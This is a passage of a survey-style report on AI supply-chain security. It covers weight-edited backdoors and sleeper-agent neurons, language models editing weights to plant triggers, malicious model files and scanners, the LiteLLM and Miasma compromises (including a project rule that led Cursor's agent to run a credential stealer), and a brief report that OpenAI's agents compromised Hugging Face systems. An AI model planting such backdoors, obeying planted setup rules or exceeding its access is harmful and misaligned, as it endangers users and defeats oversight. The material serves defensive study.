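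This reasoning assumes that the agent's software accepts and runs the command. Tanveer's edited models produced correctly formatted requests, but the experiments did not show that any software would carry them out. The Lazarus success rates likewise measure how often a model wrote or would have written a command, not how often an attacker took over a machine.

### Language models as weight editors

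Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea behind Lazarus in February 2026, when it discovered that it could edit dormant neurons individually and chain them together to produce a payload. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.5, which also developed an early version of the attack. The researchers then spent months formalising the method and testing it on more models. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) made the work public on 10 November and emphasised that AI agents can also find such edits.

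Other researchers were already using language models to edit weights for benign purposes. Rikiya Takehi and others used GPT-6 Astra to repair a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by changing 0.016% of its weights. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers called the approach weight-space programming. Within weeks, two teams had tested whether language models could use it to plant backdoors.

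In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model, edit a backdoor into a target model's weights on a low reasoning setting. They asked in plain language for a backdoor that would make the target label positive reviews as negative when a lone section sign (§) followed the prompt, but ignore similar strings, such as two section signs. DeepSeek could inspect the target's structure, run it on examples and do linear algebra, but it had no training tools and no hints about which layer to change.

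In 18 sessions on three target models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, the backdoor worked on an average of 99.2% of triggered positive reviews, and on 97.6% of those from a review site that the editor had not used. A session took 16.5 minutes on average and cost $1.74 in fees for the editor. One edit changed 6,144 weights, which made up a single neuron's three weight vectors of 2,048 numbers each.

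The editor's first attempts were much less precise. They raised the error rate on similar strings by 25 to 55 percentage points, and the editor cut that increase to about 4 points by testing and revising its work.

In Wang, Lu and Li's *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), five language models were asked to plant backdoors in other neural networks by editing their weights. They received the weights and a written instruction but no task data, and they could not test their edits because they were not allowed to run the target model or compute gradients. All five succeeded with a small network that reads handwritten digits, and GPT-6 Astra did it by changing six weights. Four succeeded with a larger image classifier, though DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cut the classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger from 92% to 69%. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded with a language model of half a billion weights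 that classifies news articles. Its backdoor worked on every article containing the trigger and lowered accuracy on other articles by only 0.3 points.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed on that news classifier, with a success rate of 3.5%, but did well in all of Liu and colleagues' sessions. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the chance to test and revise probably explains much of the gap. A real attacker with the weights can run the model as often as they like, so Liu and colleagues' conditions are more realistic. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of their editing attempts, so their results don't show how often a new request would succeed.

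A useful edit could also hide a harmful one. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, started from Takehi's mathematics repair and changed only the 130,188 weights that the repair had already changed. The resulting model began its output with a chosen phrase on 268 of 283 prompts when they contained a particular tag, and on none of them when the tag was absent. It solved 50.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 51.5% for the original repair. Someone who commissioned the repair and checked its size and benefit would have found nothing wrong. Mendoza-Smith found the weights through gradient-based optimisation, so the experiment shows that such an edit exists but not that a language model could write one unaided.

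The methods in these studies reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Liu and colleagues observe that earlier methods relied on a person to choose the layer, gather background data and work out the update. Their editor did all of this from a written description. But both teams that used language models as editors gave them simple classification tasks on small models. The early version of Lazarus is better evidence that an AI system can help build an attack on agents, although people developed it into the method that Zeng and colleagues tested.

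The savings in time and money matter less. Fine-tuning was already cheap for small models, as Haryati and Zychlinski showed.

### What else an attacker could do with the same access

Whether weight edits deserve more attention than other attacks depends partly on the attacker's other options. An uploader controls every file in the model's package and could hide ordinary malicious code in one of them, which needs neither a trigger nor an agent. Microsoft describes malware scanning and traditional security practices as the first line of defence against such files. Edited weights are more useful to the attacker when the victim scans for malicious code or accepts only file formats that cannot carry it.

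Even against that victim, the uploader could fine-tune the model instead. When Syros and colleagues fine-tuned models on enough poisoned data, the backdoors usually worked in unfamiliar repositories. They also worked in other agent programs, but less often. Lazarus had less consistent results across programs, although the two teams used different models and tests. Editing has a clearer advantage for large models, which require expensive hardware to fine-tune.

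An insider who can overwrite a checkpoint may also be able to copy the weights, change the code that serves the model or steal access keys. If the target is the employer, these attacks are usually simpler and work immediately. Editing the weights makes more sense if the targets are the employer's customers. Write access at the developer gives the insider no access to customers' machines, but the customers will install the altered model themselves. The backdoor also stays in the released copies after the insider loses access.

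Smith and Ingram's case for ordinary cyberattacks applies to machines the attacker can already reach, but not to others that will later run the model. A backdoor in the weights can spread to those machines with the model, although a malicious software package can spread in the same way.

Prompt injection requires no write access, so far more attackers can use it. But as Zeng and colleagues note, its instructions appear in text that a defender can try to filter. A backdoor edited into the weights, however, can respond to a harmless word in a harmless document, so the filter has nothing suspicious to detect.

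Researchers made all the edits described here. A Korean news report (송, 2026, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*) mentioned no observed cases of real abuse of Lazarus, but it appeared within two days of Microsoft's announcement, too soon for the absence of known cases to mean much.

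## The case that AI systems are ordinary software

The main argument of people who see AI systems as ordinary software is that attackers take the easiest route to what they want, usually through code, configuration or credentials. Researchers planted all the backdoors described so far, and a criminal who wants the example company's cloud keys has no reason to imitate them if a stolen password or a malicious file will do. People who hold this view can accept that backdoors work and still say that a company with an unpatched server should patch it first.

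### Why attackers might ignore the model

In August 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reminded software designers that AI tools are software, according to The National Law Review's *CISA Urges Secure by Design for AI Tools* (2023). The reminder was a blog post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by Lai and Spring, who wanted developers to catalogue flaws in AI products as they do other software flaws, list models and training data among a product's components, and stop model files from running untrusted code.

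Lai and Spring's central argument is mostly about what to fix first. An attacker may want to change a model's output, for example so that a security camera misses an object. The attacker could design an input that the model misreads, but could also break into the computer and change the output there. Lai and Spring therefore consider weaknesses specific to AI "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure". They concede that some of these weaknesses remain once a developer has done everything else, and that existing practices will need additions.

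CISA kept to this position in October 2023, when it and its partners extended their general advice on secure products to makers of AI models (CISA 2023). Spring (2024) highlighted the change in a presentation three months later. More recent advice from the US National Security Agency and its allies is more mixed. It keeps general supply-chain risk management but also maps the risks to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

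The best-known evidence about attackers' choices comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022). A gradient shows how small changes to an input would change a model's error, and researchers use it to design inputs that fool the model. The team searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved this technique. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used tricks that are decades old.

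Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by the effort and money an attack requires. Researchers usually measure effort by the number of queries an attack sends to the model, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

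The phishing data would miss any page that fooled the detector completely, because they include only pages the detector was unsure about. In its slides, the team answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reported that there was still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past an intrusion detector.

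A larger problem is that these findings show that attackers prefer methods that take little effort, not that they prefer to attack the surrounding software. The phishers beat the detector's model by changing its input, without using mathematics or breaking into its server. Prompt injection works the same way, so someone who thinks prompts are the main danger could also cite the phishing case.

Smith and Ingram (2025) judge ordinary cyberattacks more practical than mathematical ones, but they cite Apruzzese and colleagues for that judgement, so their survey is not independent evidence. They also depart from the simplest version of the software view. They argue that intruders used to want higher privileges and access to more machines, but an intruder in an AI system may prefer to slow the model down, degrade its accuracy or flood its users with false alarms. They think traditional security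 assessments often miss these goals. Morris (2026), in *Security in 2026*, describes a similar finding from the network company Cisco, that attackers often target the components that feed the model information or connect it to tools, rather than the model itself. Those components are ordinary software, but an attacker may send a prompt through them.

### How opening a model file can run code

The software view has its clearest example in pickle, the format that Python, the main language of machine learning, provides for saving objects. A format for plain numbers only has to store the numbers. Pickle has to store almost any object a Python program can create, and rebuilding some of these objects means calling a function. A pickle file is therefore a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe how a program loads a model from one:

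1. The machine-learning framework finds the pickle instructions inside the model file, which may be a compressed archive.
2. A small interpreter reads the instructions in order and keeps the objects it is working on in a stack, adding and removing them at the top.
3. An import instruction names a Python function or class, and the interpreter fetches it and puts it on the stack.
4. Other instructions add the function's arguments.
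5. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function and puts the result back.
6. A stop instruction ends the process, and the interpreter hands over whatever is on top of the stack as the finished model.

In a harmless file, the function in step 3 might assemble an array of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and supply a command in step 4. The interpreter then runs the command with the user's permissions, before the user gives the model any input. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the user may not notice the attack.

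Haryati and Zychlinski argued that nobody can patch a backdoor because nothing is malfunctioning. The same is true of pickle, whose interpreter does what its designers intended. Unlike with a backdoor, though, a defender can read a pickle file's instructions, refuse some of them, or switch to a format that has none.

A restricted loader blocks some of them. It checks each import in step 3 against a list of permitted functions and classes, and stops if the file tries to import anything else. PyTorch, one of the most widely used frameworks, has used such a loader by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Its loader permits arrays of weights and a few basic types, and users can turn it off with the `weights_only` setting.

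Restricted loaders also refuse many harmless files. PickleBall, a research tool that builds a separate allowlist for each software library, still failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless models in its designers' tests. Of these, 36 were YOLO models, which detect objects in images and failed to load because they use functions that an attacker could misuse. Restricted loaders can also have security flaws. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) lists one in PyTorch, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let attackers bypass `weights_only`.

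Besides its weights, a model needs code that defines its layers and how they connect. For a common design this code comes with a trusted library, but a new or unusual model often has its own. If a user downloads that code from the stranger who supplied the weights, an attacker has another place to put a malicious command. With PyTorch Hub, one function call downloads a public repository and runs its model-loading code, with no automated security scan.

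### What safetensors removes

A Safetensors file contains no instructions. It begins with a short header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no equivalent of steps 3 and 5, so an attacker who controls the file cannot name a function for the loader to run.

Loading weights with a program that only reads a table and copies numbers removes the attack in the weights file. Attackers can still target the code that defines the model, the code that prepares its inputs, and the packages that code depends on. A chat template can still carry hidden instructions. The loader could also have a bug, although it gives attackers far fewer opportunities than one that calls functions specified in the file.

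ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks. An ONNX file describes the model's calculations as well as its weights, but only with operations from a fixed list. The documentation for scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning, calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models, but recommends it only for running them. Developers who want to continue training need a more flexible format, which is one reason pickle is still used. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026.

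### Keras and the limits of safe formats

Some frameworks have tried to offer a file that restores a complete model and is also safe to open. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined how five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model hubs handle this problem. Two of the options promised security for whole models: the "safe mode" of Keras, a framework for building neural networks, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both avoid pickle and describe the model in JSON, a text format for data.

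Keras had a well-known weak point in its Lambda layers, which let a developer use any Python function as a network layer. Keras saves the function's compiled code in the model file, so opening the file can run that code. Safe mode, on by default, blocks such layers. But Smith and Ingram point out that Keras would still load vulnerable code from files made with older versions, so even users with an up-to-date library were exposed.

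Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of Keras and Skops and found six new flaws, three in each. All six allowed code execution.

In the first Keras flaw, which did not involve Lambda layers, the JSON description could name a Python function from outside Keras as if it were a layer, and Keras would import and call it. An attacker could therefore repeat steps 3 and 5 of the pickle process in a file that contained only text and numbers. The developers responded by limiting imports mostly to Keras's own modules. The researchers then found that those modules included a function that turns safe mode off, and a malicious file could call it. In the third case, Keras ignored users' requests for safe mode when they opened files in an older format, and it gave no warning.

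Skops asks users to approve unfamiliar types before it opens a file. Two of the Skops flaws arose because it checked one part of an entry and acted on another, so a user could approve something harmless and load something else. The third was in a tool that writes documentation for models. If a file was not in the expected format, the tool silently switched to a loader based on pickle.

The developers have fixed all six flaws. When the researchers reported the third Keras flaw, Google's security team at first declined to act and said it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary. The team added, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." Keras's developers disagreed and fixed the flaw.

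These flaws suggest that the risk depends on how much a file can make the loader do, whatever the format. JSON is only data, but Keras and Skops used it to describe Python objects and functions, which they then built.

The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. They showed each person short scripts that opened a shared model and asked how comfortable they would be running them, on a scale of 1 to 10. With Keras's safe mode off, the average was 4.5, and 44 people worried about code execution. With it on, the average was 7.8, and eight people worried, four of them security specialists. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting raised the average less, from 5.9 to 7.0. Of the 53 people, 39 said they would be more comfortable if model hubs scanned their files.

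The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and direct contact. Participants were also right to prefer safe mode to no protection. But it is worrying that so few still thought code execution was possible, since the setting's name may have convinced them that Keras had prevented it.

### Scanners and restricted loaders compared

Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented that it scans uploads. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test files with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site combines the results of several scanners and shows the most severe one. It labelled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. It also labelled Keras models "Unsafe" if they had a Lambda layer that did nothing.

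Most scanners for pickle files look for the names of dangerous functions, which causes false alarms because harmless models use some of the same functions. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, looks at how a model uses them. It has the machine-learning framework find the pickle instructions, so that it examines the same ones a user would load, and simulates them without running any risky step. It then removes the routine parts of the simulation record and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as building a model or doing something else.

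The researchers tested it on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It caught every malicious file and raised an average of seven false alarms. It took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other scanners.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-MOAT, a tool that opens a model in an isolated environment and monitors what it does to the computer. Ordinary programs vary too much for a single list of normal actions to cover them, but models in the same framework do much the same things when they load, such as reading their own file and reserving memory. The researchers listed between 4 and 21 expected actions for each framework and stage of use. RE-MOAT flags any other action, such as connecting to an outside server.

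The first three columns of figures in the table come from DITTO's test and the last two from RE-MOAT's, which used 254 harmless and 80 malicious files. For restricted loaders, a false alarm means refusing to open a harmless file.

| Tool | Could not scan | False alarms | Missed attacks | False alarms, RE-MOAT's test | Missed attacks, RE-MOAT's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 20.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
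| PickleScan (scanner) | 1.7% | 28.7% | 0% | – | – |
| Fickling (scanner and loader) | 1.1% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 37.8% | 0% |
| DITTO (scanner) | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | – | – |
| PyTorch `weights_only` (restricted loader) | – | – | – | 37.8% | 0% |
| PickleBall (restricted loader) | – | – | – | 20.5% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT (dynamic analysis) | – | – | – | 0% | 26.2% |

Fickling's false alarm rate differs greatly between the two tests, probably because the teams used different parts of the tool. Qin and colleagues used its default scanner, which permits only a few built-in functions, while Digregorio and colleagues describe a loading mechanism made for machine-learning models. The rates therefore depend partly on the tool's configuration.

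RE-MOAT's 26.2% comes from a dispute about what counts as an attack. Of the 21 files it missed, 18 only print a message or do something similar, and the other three never carry out a harmful action. The researchers consider all 21 harmless, and RE-MOAT made no errors under their labels. Those labels are reasonable for a tool that looks for damage, but a file that prints a message when opened shows that its author can run code, and a hub's operators might well want to know about it.

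RE-MOAT also detected all 31 demonstration attacks the team tried, including some that begin only when someone uses the model, after a restricted loader has finished loading it. It flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They did not inspect the files it passed, so nobody knows how many malicious ones it missed.

Malicious files are so rare that even a low false alarm rate can be a burden. At its rate of 0.7%, DITTO would raise about 546 false alarms on those 77,974 files, alongside the 23 real ones. PickleScan would raise more than 22,000 at its own rate. Both estimates are rough, because DITTO's test included many files chosen for being hard to scan.

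Each tool also has files it cannot handle. DITTO reads only pickle files and needs to know which function the user will load the file with. Its results also depend on the language model used as the judge. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. Because the language model reads material the attacker wrote, DITTO is itself open to prompt injection. It resisted the one attempt Qin and colleagues describe, but they accept that a better one might succeed.

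RE-MOAT has to run the model, so it needs every package the model depends on. The researchers left out 10,815 Hugging Face files, about 12% of those they collected, because packages were missing. They had already excluded files larger than 16 gibibytes, which rules out many large language models unless the developer has split the weights into smaller files. A malicious model could also avoid harmful actions when it detects monitoring, as some ordinary malware does, though the researchers know of no model that does this yet.

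### What a safe file does not show

None of these tools examines what a model has learned. RE-MOAT explicitly excludes attacks on a model's predictions. If an attacker saved one of the Lazarus models in safetensors, a scanner looking for executable code would correctly find none. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) argues more broadly that traditional security measures alone cannot meet the challenges of the AI supply chain.

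People who hold the software view could answer by extending Google's remark. If models are code, then a model from a stranger is an untrusted program even when its file contains only numbers, and security teams already know how to run untrusted programs. The usual precautions are much the same as those Hu and colleagues recommend for agents, and they also do little about insecure code that the user asked for.

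They could also return to Lai and Spring's point about what to fix first. A malicious pickle file works as soon as someone opens it, while a backdoor needs its trigger and, if the payload is a command, an agent that will run it. A company that still opens pickle files from strangers should stop doing that before it worries about backdoors.

But if attackers choose the method that takes the least effort, we should also expect them to change methods when an easy one stops working. If a company accepts only safetensors files and trusted model code, an attacker who wants to use a downloaded model against it has to put the attack in the weights. Language models that can edit weights have made that easier. The attacker could also ignore model files and attack the company's packages, accounts and servers, where ordinary intrusions still work.

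## Attacks on the packages, accounts and servers around a model

An attacker who wants a company's training data, fine-tuned weights or cloud keys can often get them without attacking the model. A program running on a developer's computer can usually read whatever the developer can read, including access keys. A malicious package can therefore copy the keys, and the attacker can use them to log in to the company's cloud storage as an employee would.

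Attackers targeted LiteLLM twice in 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls the keys stored in the gateway the most valuable in a company's AI system, because a gateway needs a key for each provider.

### The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system published a version of the package that stole credentials. The maintainers' final account, Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a mistake almost five months earlier:

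1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to a tool the company used to run agents. The team soon removed the file and noted that the key needed cancelling, but never cancelled it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and copied a GitHub access token from it. GitHub is the site where LiteLLM keeps its code. The tool needed the token only to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.
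3. The attacker ran automated jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token.
5. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM normally requires approval from an account locked to a device in its office, but had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster.
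6. The release system built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to get past "multiple independent security controls". The controls look much less independent in Wang's account, because the owner's token could switch off several of them. Wang concedes that the attacker could also have removed the two-person rule, and thinks the attacker used separate tokens to attract less attention.

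The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, and on sites that distribute LiteLLM as a container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program. The maintainers noticed shortly before 13:00. The package was gone from PyPI by 13:23 and the container images were gone by 14:20. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The number of victims is probably lower, because automated build systems often download the same package many times.

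In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found two malicious components that ran every time Python started. One stole credentials, and the other was a backdoor in the older sense of the word, a program that lets an intruder back into a machine. Endor Labs notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* that neither required the user to run LiteLLM. Both components ran if the package was installed and any Python program started afterwards.

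According to Cornelißen, the malware collected:

- keys for logging in to servers
- credentials for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts
- secrets from build systems
- tokens for AI coding tools
- passwords saved in browsers
- the model providers' keys in LiteLLM's database

On a cloud machine, it also requested the machine's own credentials. At the example company, this would be enough to copy the repositories and probably the fine-tuned weights and training data, depending on what each key could access.

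The attacker seems to have had the simpler aim of using AI models through stolen accounts. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Wang likewise found that the intruder in LiteLLM's own systems mostly looked for keys to AI models. But by 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, so there is little evidence about what else the attacker did with the stolen keys.

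### The March compromise

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the first malicious version of LiteLLM reached PyPI on 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, gives 10:52 on the same day for the second. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) dates the first compromise to 2024, which appears to be a mistake.

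The attackers had already compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, and used it to get in. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the newest version of Trivy and ran it in the same environment that held LiteLLM's publishing credentials, so the malicious scanner could read them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers then probably bypassed the official release system and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI.

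The maintainers say these versions were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing. PyPI received its first user report an hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when a 40-minute window would already have closed. The download count also supports the longer figure. LiteLLM gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute on average. That rate would produce about 80,000 installs of all versions in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone.

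| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | Compromised security scanner | Exposed key that nobody cancelled |
| How they published | Direct upload with stolen credentials | LiteLLM's official release system |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container images | Unaffected | Malicious |

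The largest estimate of the damage in March comes from the security company CloudSEK. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's figures of 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. CloudSEK produced these figures by reconstructing who might have been exposed, not by counting confirmed thefts, and says they need independent verification.

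After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system, began replacing permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones, and started signing its container images. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to recognise a release published with stolen credentials. These changes addressed that attack well, but in October the attacker took control of the release system, which then signed the malicious version like any other release.

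Pinning package versions also gave less protection in October than in March. In March, users of the official container image were safe because LiteLLM had built it from a pinned list of package versions. In October, the images themselves were malicious, including those labelled as the latest and stable releases.

### Miasma and infection on opening a project

In both LiteLLM attacks, the victim had to install or run something. The Miasma worm, which spread in June 2026, could infect a developer who only opened a project.

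Miasma developed from Shai-Hulud, a worm that had spread through npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, since September 2025. A version called Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in May 2026. LiteLLM reported that this version had put malware in more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, one of them the official package for calling models from the French developer Mistral.

NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* divides Miasma's spread into three waves. On 1 June the worm infected 32 packages in a collection belonging to the software company Red Hat. The attackers had hijacked the credentials of the publishing system, so these packages carried valid provenance signatures. On 3 June it infected another 57 npm packages, using a different installation step that most security tools did not check. From 3 to 5 June it stopped using packages and added malicious files directly to code repositories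 on GitHub.

Many development tools read settings from the project folder and can run a command when they open it, for example to set up the project. One malicious change to a Microsoft repository left the source code alone but added a program that stole credentials and settings files for four tools. Downloading the repository was safe. Opening it in one of the tools could start the program:

- Claude Code and Gemini CLI, two AI coding agents, ran it through a feature that executes a command at the start of each session.
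- VS Code, a code editor, ran it as an automatic task when the developer opened the folder.
- Cursor, an AI code editor, gave its agent a written rule from the project, which told the agent to run the program as part of the setup.

Only the attack on Cursor depended on a model obeying text, although NSFOCUS presents this as a new weakness of AI programming tools. In the other three tools, ordinary software followed a settings file, and the attack on VS Code needed no AI. Miasma therefore gives some support to people who worry most about prompts, but more to those who say AI systems fail the way other software does.

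Once running, the worm searched for GitHub, npm and cloud credentials and used those it found to put malicious files in more repositories. It also left a decoy token on the machine and deleted the user's files if anyone cancelled that token. This made cleanup dangerous, because cancelling tokens is normally among the first things a security team does after a theft.

On 5 June GitHub's automated systems disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. NSFOCUS describes a malicious change to only one of them, so the worm may have altered fewer than 73. The shutdown itself broke build systems at other companies that depended on some of the repositories.

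The attackers probably got into Microsoft's repositories with credentials they already had. The same contributor's account had been used to infect a Microsoft package on 19 May, 17 days earlier. NSFOCUS thinks that either nobody had replaced the account's token since then or the worm had stolen the new one. It attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a group that investigators also link to the March compromise of LiteLLM. That attribution is uncertain because the Mini Shai-Hulud toolkit had been public since May and other criminals could have used it.

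### Servers left open to the internet

Attackers don't need stolen credentials when a server requires none. Ray, an open-source framework made by the company Anyscale, runs programs that users submit, spreading training and other large jobs across many machines. For years it accepted programs without a password because Anyscale expected customers to keep Ray on a private network. If a customer left it open to the internet, anyone who found it could run code on the whole cluster.

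The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been compromising Ray servers since the previous September. They mined cryptocurrency on the servers' processors and had access to passwords, cloud keys and the models themselves. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign that used Ray's own scheduling features to spread malware. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, though not all of them were necessarily compromised. Ray 2.52, released that month, added a login token, but administrators had to turn it on.

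The same kind of mistake was still common in September 2026. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. Shriki's team at Wiz then used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for ways to do more damage. They found a flaw that let outsiders open a session with an invented token, and confirmed it on hundreds of servers. Another flaw let a logged-in user take full control of the machine and steal its cloud credentials.

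A shared model hub is a more valuable target than any one company's server because an intruder who could alter its files could affect everyone who downloads them, including companies whose own servers are secure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, one such hub.

### From access to tampering

Most of these attackers stole credentials or computing power. Someone with the same access could also change how a model turns out, and at least one company insider has done so. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected and that online reports of damage to more than 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million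 yuan, about $1.1 million. The case shows that an insider with ordinary access can disrupt training, though the known harm was lost work rather than hidden behaviour in a released model.

Rahaman and colleagues studied a more precise form of interference that uses malicious extensions to a runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations on particular hardware. Runtimes accept extensions from outside developers because no runtime can support every kind of chip. For speed, these extensions work directly on the numbers in memory, so a malicious one can read and change them during training without altering the dataset or the training script.

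In each step of training, the runtime calculates a gradient gᵢ for every example in a batch. This gradient shows how changing each weight would change the error on that example. In its simplest form, the update to the weights θ is:

θ ← θ − (η/n) Σ gᵢ, summed over the n examples in the batch

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In a batch of 100 examples, one poisoned example normally has a hundredth of the influence. When the extension detects an example with an invisible mark the attacker added, it multiplies the example's gradient and inserts the example again in later batches. If it multiplied the gradient by 50 and repeated this in 100 batches, the example would have about as much influence as 5,000 ordinary appearances. In terms of the two losses that a poisoned model learns to satisfy, the extension makes B much larger and does not change C.

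With this help, a single poisoned image planted a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image datasets, whereas success rates with so little poison were near zero without it. The researchers also used the extension to steal training settings, such as the learning rate, by hiding them in the finished weights or in the model's answers. They recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset they tried. Five malware scanners did not flag the extension.

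An extension's access depends on the runtime. The training version of ONNX Runtime, the researchers' main target, exposes gradients and weights to extensions. PyTorch gives less direct access, and a plugin for TensorRT, which runs trained models on Nvidia chips, can access only the inputs to its own operation.

As with weight editing, an attacker with this much access could steal the keys instead. Rahaman and colleagues answer that opening network connections or starting other programs can alert security monitors, while their extension only does arithmetic that runtimes normally do. It therefore suits a patient attacker who wants to affect a model's future users. The LiteLLM case, which they cite as a precedent, shows that people will install a malicious package, but not that criminals want to use one for this purpose.

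Some packages can control a model's output without altering its weights at all. You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, attacked image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. If no more randomness enters along the way, the starting noise z and the prompt c completely determine the image:

x = f(z, c; θ)

The researchers replaced the function that supplies the noise with one that always returned a z they had chosen. When the user typed the prompt the researchers had prepared for, three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the chosen image exactly in 100 trials. For settings that add fresh noise at every step, the researchers fixed the random-number generator's seed, or starting point, which made all the later noise predictable too.

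The abstract overstates the result by describing the attack as independent of the user's prompt. An attacker who did not know the prompt could influence the generated image but not choose it. Similarity to the intended image was only 0.22 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for unrelated noise.

You and colleagues also call the attack inherently undetectable. No check of the weights can detect it, since the model file is identical to the official one, but the attacker has to change code somewhere, and comparing the installed packages with clean copies could reveal the change. The researchers propose supplying the noise from a quantum device, whose output nobody can predict. This worked in their tests because the program no longer called the altered function. A trusted ordinary generator should work for the same reason, but neither would help if the attacker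 could also replace the noise on its way to the model.

As at the example company, cleaning the machine and replacing the model are separate repairs. A fresh copy of the image generator would still get its noise from the malicious package, and removing the training extension would leave the backdoor in any model it had already altered.

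## The case that the prompt is the main way in

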